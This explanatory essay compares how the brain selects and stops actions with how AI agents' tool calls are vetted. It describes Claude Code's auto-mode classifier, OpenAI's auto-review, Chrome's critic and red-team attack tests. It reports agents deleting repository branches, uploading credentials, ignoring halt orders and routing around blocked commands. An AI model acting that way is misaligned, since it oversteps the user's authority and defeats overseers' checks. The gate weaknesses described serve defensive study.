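# How the brain selects, stops and vetoes actions, and what this teaches about vetting the actions of AI agents

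## The brain circuits, the AI agents and what a good comparison requires

Neuroscientists use the term "action control" for the processes by which a brain selects one action among many, starts it, and stops or alters it when circumstances change. Much of this depends on the basal ganglia, a set of linked nuclei (clusters of nerve cells) deep in the brain, and on areas at the front of the cortex. Developers of AI agents have recently faced a problem that sounds similar. In an AI agent, a language model chooses steps and a program carries them out, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Some of those steps cause irreversible harm, so developers add checks between what the model proposes and what the computer does. Several writers now suggest the brain as a pattern for such checks. How well it serves depends on which part of action control they borrow, and the parts are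 easy to confuse.

### Selecting, gating, restraining, cancelling and vetoing

A woman reaches for a cup of tea, sees steam rising from it and stops with her hand in mid-air. A coding agent asked to free some disk space proposes a command that would delete a folder containing the only copy of a customer database. In both examples, an action that should not be completed has been started or proposed. Five different concepts apply to them.

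| Notion | The woman and the cup | The agent and the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting: settling on one action among several | She goes for the cup and leaves the glass beside it | The model proposes deleting the folder, when it could have compressed old logs or asked the user |
| Gating: holding a ready action back until something releases it | The reach is ready, but the arm stays still until the brain lifts its inhibition | The deletion waits until a check allows it |
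| Restraining: not starting an action | She sees the steam first and keeps her hand in her lap | The model finds no backup and never proposes the deletion |
| Cancelling: stopping an action already in preparation or under way | She sees the steam with her hand halfway there | The deletion is running, and a stop order ends it with some of the files gone |
| Vetoing: calling off an action on becoming aware that one is about to do it | She feels the urge to reach and decides against it, with no steam to prompt her | No clear counterpart |

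Weber, Kemp and Hinder (2026), in *Has stopping stopped making sense?*, trace the distinction between restraining and cancelling an action to two laboratory tasks. In a go/no-go task, each trial shows either a signal to respond or a signal to refrain. In a stop-signal task, every trial shows a signal to respond, and on some trials a stop signal follows a moment later, when the person is already preparing the response. Scores on the two tasks overlap a good deal statistically, but brain imaging shows activity in partly different areas, and electrical recordings differ in their timing. If no-go trials are rare and the pace is quick, people may begin to respond on every trial and then have to cancel on the no-go trials, as they do in a stop-signal task.

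Agents have trouble with restraint too. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives them multi-stage analyses in which a prerequisite has sometimes failed, so the agent should stop. GPT-6-astra stopped in 23% of these cases, and in 79% when the instructions accepted a justified stop as a way of completing the task. But the rate at which it continued when it should have fell from 82% to 67%, so some of the improvement came from stopping more often in general. The instruction did little for most of the other agents, and 12 of the 13 in the benchmark still stopped correctly less than half the time.

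Unlike selecting and stopping, vetoing requires awareness by definition. Researchers disagree about whether people have this power. In writing about AI agents, "veto" has a much weaker meaning. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) offered language models six possible answers, one of which was "veto", and tested whether the choice followed the facts that should decide it. That is a reasonable thing to test, but it has no bearing on whether a person can become aware of a coming movement and call it off.

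### The circuit that holds movement back

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. Its frontal areas hold plans and send commands towards the muscles. Large parts of the cortex also send signals to the striatum, where they enter the basal ganglia. Signals leave the basal ganglia through the output nuclei, which are the internal globus pallidus and the substantia nigra pars reticulata. Cells in these nuclei fire all the time and inhibit whatever they connect to, including movement centres in the brainstem. They also inhibit the thalamus, a relay near the middle of the brain that sends signals back to the frontal cortex. The basal ganglia therefore suppress movement at rest.

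Cells in the striatum release a movement by quieting the output nuclei that were holding it back. Neuroscientists call this disinhibition, because the circuit is freed to act by the removal of inhibition and is not driven directly. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience's *Basal ganglia*, an online reference text, compares it to a green traffic light, which lets waiting cars go but has no effect on an empty road. The route that releases movement is called the direct pathway. Two other routes, the indirect and hyperdirect pathways, hold movement back. Both pass through the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that excites the output nuclei and so strengthens their inhibition of movement. The hyperdirect pathway runs straight from the cortex to the subthalamic nucleus and is the fastest of the three.

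On the usual account, the woman's reach began when the direct pathway released it, and the sight of steam sent a signal from her frontal cortex to the subthalamic nucleus that put the brake back on. Weber and colleagues caution that researchers still argue over what each pathway contributes to stopping. Researchers also disagree about how actions are selected. Some hold that the basal ganglia pick a single winning action. Others hold that they turn many movements up or down at once and leave the final choice to circuits downstream, which is the view Computational Cognitive Neuroscience favours.

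Two frontal areas recur in research on stopping: the inferior frontal gyrus, on the side of the frontal lobe, and the pre-supplementary motor area, near the top of the brain at the midline. In imaging studies reviewed by Weber and colleagues, activity in both areas correlates with people's estimated stopping speed. In studies using brain stimulation, disrupting these areas slowed stopping but did not change how fast people started. The stimulation results are stronger evidence, since a correlation alone could reflect attention or effort. A third area, the anterior cingulate cortex on the inner face of the frontal lobe, matters more for weighing an action's downsides.

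The basal ganglia are very old. Lampreys, jawless fish with little cortex, have essentially the same structures as rodents and primates. Any lessons from the circuit therefore come from animals that have one body and very little time to act.

### The loop of an AI agent

A language model only takes in and produces text, so an ordinary program around it, called the harness, carries out its actions. The harness sends the model the user's task, a description of the available tools and a record of everything so far. The model returns a tool call, a single proposed action in a fixed format, such as a shell command, a web request or a file deletion. The harness reads the call, runs it and adds the result to the record. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of a tool call.

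A check can sit at several points in this loop, including in the model's own reasoning before it proposes anything. In *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026), standing instructions require the model to name its intended action, check it against a set of rules, and then proceed, correct itself or pass the matter to a person. The same model therefore chooses the action and applies the rules. In the paper's supply-chain example, a purchase order of $45,000 goes to a manager because the limit for unapproved orders is $10,000.

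A check can also sit between the proposal and its execution. This kind of check, an action gate, allows the tool call, blocks it or refers it to someone. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a strict version in which the model proposes an action, a separate checker with no language model in it decides whether to allow it, and trusted code executes it. If the checker works correctly and every action has to pass through it, nothing the model writes can make a forbidden action run. A permitted action can still be foolish, because the guarantee covers only permission.

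Later in the loop, the harness can kill a running command, or inspect the result and try to repair the damage. For the folder, the best time to intervene is earlier, while the deletion is still a line of text. The harness can keep that text waiting indefinitely, which isn't possible with an arm movement that has already begun.

### Who makes the comparison

Some comparisons between agents and brains are just figures of speech. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), a survey, calls the language model the agent's "brain" and compares the agent's tools to limbs, but the engineering doesn't depend on the comparison. Other papers draw more detailed comparisons. *Biological Blueprints for Next Generation AI Systems* (2019) describes how candidate actions come from the cortex and the basal ganglia help select among them. *Brain-inspired AI Agent* (2024) matches an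 agent's modules to named brain areas, assigning decision-making to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and action to the primary motor cortex.

Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, built and tested a planner that splits the work among several modules, each a separately instructed language model. An Actor proposes moves, and a Monitor, based on research into how people detect conflict, rejects moves that break the rules and sends back feedback. On the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of disks and pegs, the planner proposed no illegal moves, even on problems larger than its examples, while simpler ways of using the same model produced many. This is good evidence for having a monitor, but weaker evidence for using the brain as a guide to design, because the experiment compared the planner with other software designs, and an engineer could have come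 up with a rule-checker without reading any neuroscience.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap of about a hundred pages by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), makes the broadest case for looking to the brain. It reasons that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they cope with unfamiliar conditions, explore without too much harm and cooperate. These traits depend on the brain's architecture and how it learns, so studying the brain may suggest ways to make AI safer. The roadmap evaluates eight proposals, including simulating brains in detail, training AI systems on brain recordings, and working out what the brain's own reward signals are. None of the eight concerns the gating of actions. The roadmap does discuss the basal ganglia, but as part of the system for learning from reward.

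Mineault and colleagues acknowledge the obvious objection that humans wage war and fall for manipulation, and answer that one should copy only selected properties of the brain. That requires a way to select them. They borrow a useful distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Software can follow the procedure of holding every action until something releases it, but it doesn't need the parts the brain uses to release an action, which are cells that inhibit the cells that inhibit the thalamus. Mineault and colleagues also concede that the field lacks a theory of when and why imitating the brain makes AI safer.

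Agent papers from 2026 differ in how much they claim for the comparison with the brain. Jia uses ideas from cognitive control only to motivate the design of a test. In *When to Think Deeply*, He and Feng (2026) describe an "inhibition controller" they built to hold back a model's quick answer, and they call the framing a computational analogy, not a claim about biology. Bandara and colleagues claim more, pairing human inhibitory control with their rule check and calling this a functional parallel, "not a metaphor imposed on AI systems." Yet some of their own evidence seems to weaken the parallel. They cite studies of patients with prefrontal damage who can state a rule but still fail to follow it. Putting rules into a model's instructions ensures that it can state them, but whether it follows them has to be measured in each system.

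### Four questions to ask of each lesson

*Is the problem the same?* The woman knows what steam means, and her difficulty is halting an arm that is already moving. People in stop-signal experiments also know exactly what the signal requires. The agent's difficulty is that nothing in the command shows that the folder is the only copy. Someone or something has to find that out, and the ability to stop faster would not help. Research on stopping is therefore most useful when a stop order exists and has to take effect, and much less useful when the hard part is telling a dangerous action from a harmless one.

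*Does the neuroscience support the mechanism claimed?* A comparison can use the right terms and still get the mechanism wrong. *From S3Q Theory to Implementation* (2026) proposes an agent with a "suppression gate" that follows the formula m = (1 − g)u, where u is the chosen command, m is the part that reaches the motors, and g ranges from 0 (the whole command passes) to 1 (nothing passes). Constant inhibition in the basal ganglia makes stillness the default, but the paper makes action the default and calls this consistent with that inhibition. If the part that computes g fails and leaves it at 0, every action goes through, whereas a gate that worked like the brain's would stay shut when the releasing signal was missing.

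*Does the mechanism still help without the brain's biological limits?* It may be unnecessary in software, where the time pressure is gone, or too weak, because attackers can target an agent. In recordings that Weber and colleagues cite, muscle activity in healthy young adults starts to fall about 160 milliseconds after a stop signal. A simple response takes only 200 to 230 milliseconds from start to finish, so the brain has no time to hold an action and think it over. Its actions must also compete for one body, while an agent can often run several tool calls at once or try them on a copy of the folder. But agents read web pages and emails that strangers have written, and a hidden instruction in one of them can steer the model, a threat that the woman's striatum doesn't face. Bandara and colleagues list this weakness among the limits of their own analogy.

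Brain research is useful to engineers when it gives them a measurement, a kind of failure to look for or a design choice that they would otherwise have missed. The strict gate in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* is what security engineers call a reference monitor, a component that every request must pass. Calling it basal ganglia for software doesn't change the design or give any reason to trust it more.

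### Three verdicts

A lesson *carries over* when the answer to all four questions is yes. It *carries over with a change* when the problem is shared and the neuroscience is sound, but the benefit has to take a different form because software lacks the brain's limits. It is *metaphor only* when the problem differs, when the evidence does not support the claimed mechanism, when the lesson is useful only under the brain's biological limits, or when engineers had the idea anyway. Software can get this last verdict and still be excellent, because the verdict applies only to what the brain contributes.

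One lesson that carries over is to distinguish a stopping process that never starts from one that starts but fails. In stop-signal tasks, the first kind is called a trigger failure. Weber and colleagues note that trigger failures are infrequent but badly distort estimates of stopping speed. Children with ADHD, for instance, are typically no slower to stop than other children, but their stopping times vary more, with a longer tail of slow stops, which points to lapses of attention. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents were ordered to halt in the middle of a task, and none of 40 stopped. When the order appeared in a tool's output, none of them acknowledged it. When it came as a prompt, all of them acknowledged it and carried on. If the order goes unnoticed, it needs a better channel, but if agents notice it and carry on, the harness needs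 to end the task itself. This distinction doesn't depend on millisecond timing, and an engineer can count the two failures separately without any neuroscience, but stopping research adds statistical models that distinguish lapses from slowness using behaviour alone.

In the standard model of the stop-signal task, a going process and a stopping process run side by side, and whichever finishes first decides whether the person responds. Stopping an AI agent's deletion that is already under way is a similar race, and more files are lost every second. If the agent has only proposed the deletion, the harness can avoid the race by holding the deletion until the check has finished.

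Modules that take a name from the brain and little else are easy to classify as metaphor only. *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audits an agent system whose documentation claims 25 cognitive mechanisms. In 18 of the modules, the computed value never reaches any output, and none of the other seven affects what the system does next. The "thalamic filter" consists of text patterns and a fixed routing table. It connects to four other modules but calls none of them. The "dopamine system" should learn to predict reward, but on a test problem with five states its estimates grew to around 10 to the power of 131, and the code that calls it discards the reward value. Faults like these can sometimes be fixed. When Chen and colleagues repaired the system's planner, its success rate on test tasks rose from 2.8% to 100%. A repaired thalamic filter might work just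 as well, but it would still be a list of text patterns that isn't based on how the thalamus works.

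## How an AI agent's actions are vetted before they run

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before most commands and file changes, which made the user the action gate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of the requests and over time stopped checking closely what they were approving. To avoid the requests, users could either confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what its commands can reach but takes work to configure, or turn the requests off and go without protection.

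In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a second language model, called the classifier, decides whether an action may run. Interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in this mode on every plan. Anthropic designed it in response to accidents in its own incident log. Claude had deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to run changes on a live database. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, meaning that the model is trying to help but goes further than the user wanted. The classifier should also help against honest mistakes, hidden instructions planted by attackers and models with goals of their own, since blocking an action works whatever the cause.

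### One deletion, step by step

Suppose the agent that is freeing disk space proposes a shell command to delete the folder with the only copy of the customer database. The harness first compares the tool call with fixed rules. Tools that can only read or search are on a built-in allowlist and run immediately. Users can add their own rules, but auto mode suspends any that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as permission for every command beginning with "python", because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier. The deletion matches nothing on the list, so it goes to the next check.

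The harness then lets through most edits to files inside the project folder, because version control keeps earlier versions, so the user can review the changes later. The deletion doesn't qualify because it is a shell command. But if the database were inside the project folder, an agent could overwrite it with the file-editing tool without the classifier checking the edit.

Everything else goes to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so neither those explanations nor text on a hostile web page can mislead it. Its instructions contain more than twenty rules on what to block, a short list of exceptions and a strict test of consent. Under that test, the user has authorised only what they asked for, not what the agent chose by itself. A request to free disk space doesn't cover deleting this particular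 folder, and Anthropic's current documentation lists irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session among the actions blocked by default.

The classifier works in two stages. Stage one is instructed to err on the side of blocking, and it outputs a single yes or no without reasoning. If it clears the command, the command runs; otherwise, stage two receives the same input, but with a final instruction to reason carefully, and its decision is final. Reasoning requires more computation, but most actions clear stage one, so the classifier reasons only about the few that are flagged.

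The folder is still a hard case, but Anthropic has since given the classifier more information. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the harness now runs a status check on the code repository and tells the classifier whether any files have changes that aren't saved in the repository's history. The check might show that the database files are not under version control, but it can't show whether a backup exists on another machine. The classifier also blocks a forced deletion of a folder when the command specifies the folder with a variable whose value the classifier can't find in the conversation. The agent can then retry with the actual path.

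### What happens after a block

The agent can continue its task after a block. The harness returns the refusal to the agent in place of the tool's result, with a reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block. The agent might compress old logs, for example. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to just one retry. On a long job, even a low rate of false alarms would otherwise stop the work repeatedly.

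The user can also approve a blocked action, but the approval has to be specific. For a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history, the user has to name the branch, because general permission to force-push doesn't lift the block. For a few kinds of action, such as sending secrets to an outside service, no approval in the conversation is enough, and the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

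Retries give a determined or confused agent more chances to get something dangerous through. Anthropic reported a 17% miss rate in March. If each attempt independently had that chance of passing, at least one of three attempts would pass 43% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since the same classifier gets much the same record each time, but the risk still grows with each try. Auto mode therefore pauses after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and the harness goes back to asking the user.

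When auto mode was new, the harness ended an unattended run at this point because there was nobody to ask. Under Anthropic's current rules, the harness still blocks the action but lets the agent keep working. This prevents a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it also removes the limit on attempts when no one is watching. If the classifier fails to return a usable verdict, the harness denies the action.

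An agent can also start subagents, which each take on part of the job. This creates a loophole, because the main agent's instructions to a subagent appear where a user's request normally would. If the main agent tells a subagent to delete the folder, the order looks as if it came from the user. The classifier therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with what the user asked for. It then checks each of the subagent's actions as usual, and reviews the whole record when the subagent finishes, in case something the subagent read hijacked it. A bad result at this last check only adds a warning to the subagent's report, because the actions have already run.

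### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested the pipeline on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside.

| | Harmless actions blocked (real traffic) | Dangerous actions let through (real overeager) | Dangerous actions let through (artificial data theft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
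| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the gate much less annoying and somewhat less safe. Both stages have to agree before the harness blocks anything, so stage two can release what stage one caught but can never catch what stage one missed. Of 1,000 harmless actions, stage one stops 85 and stage two releases 81 of them, clearing about 95% of the false alarms. Of 1,000 dangerous actions, stage one stops 934 and only 830 are still blocked at the end. Stage two has released 104 of the 934, or about 11%. The two miss rates combine as follows:

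1 − (1 − 0.066) × (1 − 0.11) ≈ 0.17

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 harmless actions and 100 dangerous ones. Stage one alone would block 850 harmless and about 93 dangerous actions, so roughly nine in ten blocks would be mistakes. With both stages, the harness blocks 40 harmless and 83 dangerous actions, so about a third of blocks are mistakes. Anthropic could instead have let either stage block an action by itself. At most 6.6% of the dangerous actions would then get through, but the harness would block at least 8.5% of the harmless ones, and users who are already tired of interruptions might turn the gate off.

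The figures for overeager actions are rough. With 52 cases, a rate of 17% means about nine misses, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The estimate that stage two releases 11% of what stage one caught is based on only five or so actions. The set is small because it includes only dangerous actions that Claude attempted in real sessions and that someone noticed. The ones nobody noticed may be harder to catch. Anthropic has replaced the model behind the classifier since March, so the figures are better evidence about the two-stage design than about how accurate auto mode is today.

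In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier would take this as consent to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

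*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 128 prompts for server and deployment work in which the user's goal was clear but the target, the extent of the possible damage or the level of risk was not. Of the dangerous actions that followed, 81% got through. One reason was that 36.8% of all the actions that changed anything were edits inside the project, which the classifier does not check. When the usual command for cleaning up old files was unavailable, agents edited the underlying files instead, and on these clean-up tasks the miss rate reached 92.9%. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did check, it still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

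Ji and colleagues point out that these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, which are less common in ordinary work. They also tested the version from the spring, before Anthropic added the repository check. Still, many things people ask agents to do are ambiguous in this way, such as freeing some disk space.

### People at the same task

A miss rate of 17% looks less bad when compared with how often people miss dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The research vendor recorded whether the tester approved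 the command, which never actually ran.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that the classifier had allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have caught 943, hardly more than the classifier alone. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, however, so this decline compares different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been approving them faster from the start.

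Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making it the default. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code or data at risk, and might have read more carefully if a mistake could have wiped out their work. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, which suits a classifier better than the ambiguous tasks that Ji and colleagues used. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is wide enough that these problems probably don't reverse the result for commands of this kind, but they make the exact figures a poor guide to real offices.

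Records of ordinary use also suggest that people pay little attention to single requests. By August, users were approving 97% of them, though this doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic reports that when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections must be about taste or strategy rather than danger, so the two figures don't measure the same vigilance. But they do show that users are willing to say no when asked about something they understand and care about.

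Many users had already stopped reviewing commands one by one. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told the harness to stop asking about shell commands. For these people, the classifier replaces very little checking. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

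Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. If they switched to manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain more harm even if people checked carefully.

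### Tests with deliberate attacks

Harmful actions can be accidental, but an attacker can also design one to get past the gate. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version would have missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version would have caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate over both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

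Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested the gate at Anthropic's request against prompt injection, the planting of hidden instructions in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average when Claude models ran with the gate off, so the gate had few left to block. The effect of OpenAI's gate was easier to see in the same test. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access to the computer and 5.83% of the time when OpenAI's gate was on. OpenAI had already released a newer version of that gate by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

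### Other ways to build the gate

Auto-review, OpenAI's gate for its coding agent Codex, relies more on a sandbox. Codex can act freely inside the sandbox, and a separate agent reviews only the actions that would reach outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer denied seven. Codex found another way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

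Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour. This is not directly comparable with the 83% that Anthropic's classifier caught in March, because the two companies used different cases and Anthropic's came from real sessions. The design also depends on where the sandbox ends. If the customer database is inside it, Codex can delete the folder without any review. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this limit for harmful actions in general.

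Academic researchers have trained small models specifically to act as gates. For *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model that examines each tool call before it runs. It judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an attack, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe. For each training example, it started with a reward of 1 and lost a third of a point for each wrong answer. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it also reads the results of earlier tool calls. This can help it trace an action to a planted instruction, but the planted text could also influence its judgments.

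Mou and colleagues also compared ending the task at the guard's first alarm with returning the guard's analysis to the agent and letting it continue. The results below come from AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks with planted attacks, and the agent ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

| | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| Guard ends the task | 1.0% | 20.8% |
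| Guard returns feedback | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Both versions stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent completed about twice as many ordinary tasks when it received feedback. The version that ends the task also had an extra filter on its inputs, which may have affected the comparison. The result still supports Anthropic's and OpenAI's choice to let an agent continue after a block. In another set of tests, attacks succeeded 7% of the time when the agent received the guard's full analysis and 26% of the time when it received only the safety rating. This suggests that the agent should receive a full explanation of each refusal. In most Claude Code sessions, it is now told only which rule it broke.

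Google uses a similar gate in Chrome, whose agent browses websites for the user. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks whether each proposed action serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives only a summary of the action and none of the web content, which could contain an attack. If the critic rejects the action, the agent gets feedback and makes a new plan, and after repeated failures the agent can return control to the user. Fixed rules also require the user's confirmation before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) adds that Chrome stops for human approval before steps such as sending a mass email or submitting a payment. This interrupts users much less often than asking them to approve every command. Neither post gives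 error rates for the critic, so it can't be compared with the other gates.

Checking can also take far more computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors its strongest models during training and testing. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a short piece of text) it produces, and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. The whole system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as it takes to run the models it monitors. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. An agent can delete a folder in less than a second, so this monitoring can limit further damage but can't replace a check before the command runs.

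## Selection: choosing one action among competing proposals

The gates in Claude Code, Codex and Chrome judge one proposed action at a time. A brain has to choose among competing actions, because many of its parts can prompt action at the same moment and they all share one body. An animal that is hungry and thirsty and hears a rustle in the grass has reasons to eat, drink and run, but it can't do all three at once. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The Basal Ganglia*, call this a selection problem, which arises whenever two or more systems need the same limited resource at once. The resource is usually a group of muscles, but it can also be attention or memory.

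Some actions don't conflict. People can walk and chew gum at the same time because the legs and the jaw are separate resources. An animal therefore needs several selectors, and a higher level of control to rule out bad combinations, such as walking forwards while looking backwards. Redgrave and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which the top level selects a general aim such as finding food, the middle level selects an action that serves it, and the lowest level selects a pattern of muscle activity.

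AI agents have a selection problem when several subagents work through one account. One subagent may try to restart a database while another is backing it up.

### Three designs for a selector

The simplest design is a fixed order of priority. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots this way in the 1980s and took animals as the model. Brooks (1985), in *A Mobile Robot Project*, compared ordinary robot software to a diamond, which a single flaw can ruin, and animal brains to balls of mud. Evolution keeps adding lumps, the old lumps often go on working, and a brain that loses one is just a slightly smaller ball. (Brooks admitted to having learned about evolution from magazines and popular books.)

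*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986) describes the resulting design, the subsumption architecture. The design stacks layers of control, and a higher layer can suppress the output of a lower one while the lower one keeps running. In Brooks's list, the bottom layer keeps the robot from touching objects, and the layers above it make the robot wander, explore and build maps.

Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, reports that the robots soon moved around without collisions while rival machines were still computing their plans. But there is no record of Herbert, a robot that fetched soda cans from offices, doing the whole job without a mistake, and no later robot of this type did better. Gat quotes critics who found that a small change to a low layer could force them to redesign the whole controller, and that a low layer should sometimes override a higher one. Redgrave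 and colleagues add that a fixed order becomes harder to work out as the number of behaviours grows, and they think vertebrates select more flexibly.

In a design based on mutual inhibition, every competitor inhibits every other. A small lead grows because the leader weakens its rivals, which then inhibit it less. This takes a lot of wiring, because each of n competitors needs a link to each of the other n − 1, for a total of n(n − 1). Ten competitors need 90 links, and an eleventh adds 20 more, one to and one from each of the ten.

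A central switch needs far fewer links. Each competitor has one link to the switch and one back, so ten competitors need 20 links (2n) and an eleventh adds only 2. The switch also keeps selection separate from the rest of the system. When selection emerges from the whole network instead, changing one behaviour can upset the choice among all of them.

Redgrave and colleagues propose that the basal ganglia are the brain's central switch, and that mutual inhibition operates over short distances inside them. They point out that rats still eat, groom and defend themselves after losing most of the forebrain, but damage to the relevant parts of the basal ganglia seriously disrupts these behaviours. They expect much of the brain's selection to be spread over regions outside the basal ganglia.

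### What a good selector does

A selector can compare hunger with fear only if both are measured in the same units. Redgrave and colleagues call the urgency of a competing action its salience and argue that salience has to work as a common currency. Nearby food and an empty stomach both raise the salience of eating. Even a faint sign of a predator has to raise the salience of escape above that of eating, so evolution and learning have to set how much each signal counts. The selector can then choose the action with the highest salience. Prescott, Montes Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) note in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* that such a selector needs no information about an option except its salience.

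The selector should also switch cleanly between actions, so that an action with even a slight lead wins quickly and completely. It should prevent distortion, in which losing actions interfere with the winning one, as when a fleeing animal slows down to chew.

Finally, a selector needs persistence. Without it, an animal that is slightly more hungry than thirsty might take a few bites, become more thirsty than hungry, walk to the stream, take a few sips and then be hungrier again. It could spend all day walking back and forth, which researchers call dithering. A selector can prevent this by giving extra support to the action under way, so that a rival needs more than a tiny lead to take over.

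### How the 2001 model picks a winner

Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave turned the proposal into a mathematical model in two 2001 papers. *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia. I* interprets the wiring of the basal ganglia as a circuit for selecting signals, and *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia. II* analyses and simulates that circuit.

Each possible action has its own channel, made up of a group of cells in each nucleus. The channel's input is the action's salience, a number that works as a bid. The channel's output is the amount of inhibition that the output nuclei apply to the action. The basal ganglia release an action by disinhibition, so the channel with the lowest output wins.

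A bid above a threshold excites cells in the striatum that inhibit only its own channel's output. Every bid also excites the subthalamic nucleus, which raises the output of all the channels. As a result, only a bid that is strong compared with the rest ends up with a low output. Neuroscientists call this arrangement an off-centre, on-surround network.

*The Basal Ganglia viewed as an Action Selection Device* (Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave, 1998) illustrates an early version of the model with bids of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8 that arrive one after another. The table below shows the results of using the same bids in the equations from *A robot model of the basal ganglia* (Prescott, Montes González and colleagues, 2006), with five channels and without a feedback loop that later versions added. With no bids, each channel has an output of 0.17, which blocks its action completely. An action starts to pass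 when its channel's output falls below 0.17, and passes at full strength when it reaches 0.

| Bids so far | Output of channel A (bid 0.6) | Output of channel B (bid 0.5) | Output of channel C (bid 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| A and B | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| A, B and C | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.02 |

Once all three bids are present, the subthalamic nucleus adds 0.72 to every output. The striatum subtracts 0.76 from C's output but only 0.52 from A's. A neighbouring nucleus, the external globus pallidus, subtracts a little more, and the output cells have a resting activity of 0.20:

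C: 0.72 − 0.76 − 0.14 + 0.20 = 0.02

A: 0.72 − 0.52 − 0.19 + 0.20 = 0.21

C's arrival opens its own channel and closes A's, so the circuit needs no separate order to stop the first action.

Because the subthalamic nucleus excites every channel, a large number of competitors could produce so much excitation that nothing would ever win. The external globus pallidus prevents this. The subthalamic nucleus excites it, and it inhibits the subthalamic nucleus in return, so more activity leads to a stronger brake. For n equal bids of 0.6, the total activity T of the subthalamic nucleus is:

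T = 0.93n / (1 + 0.9n)

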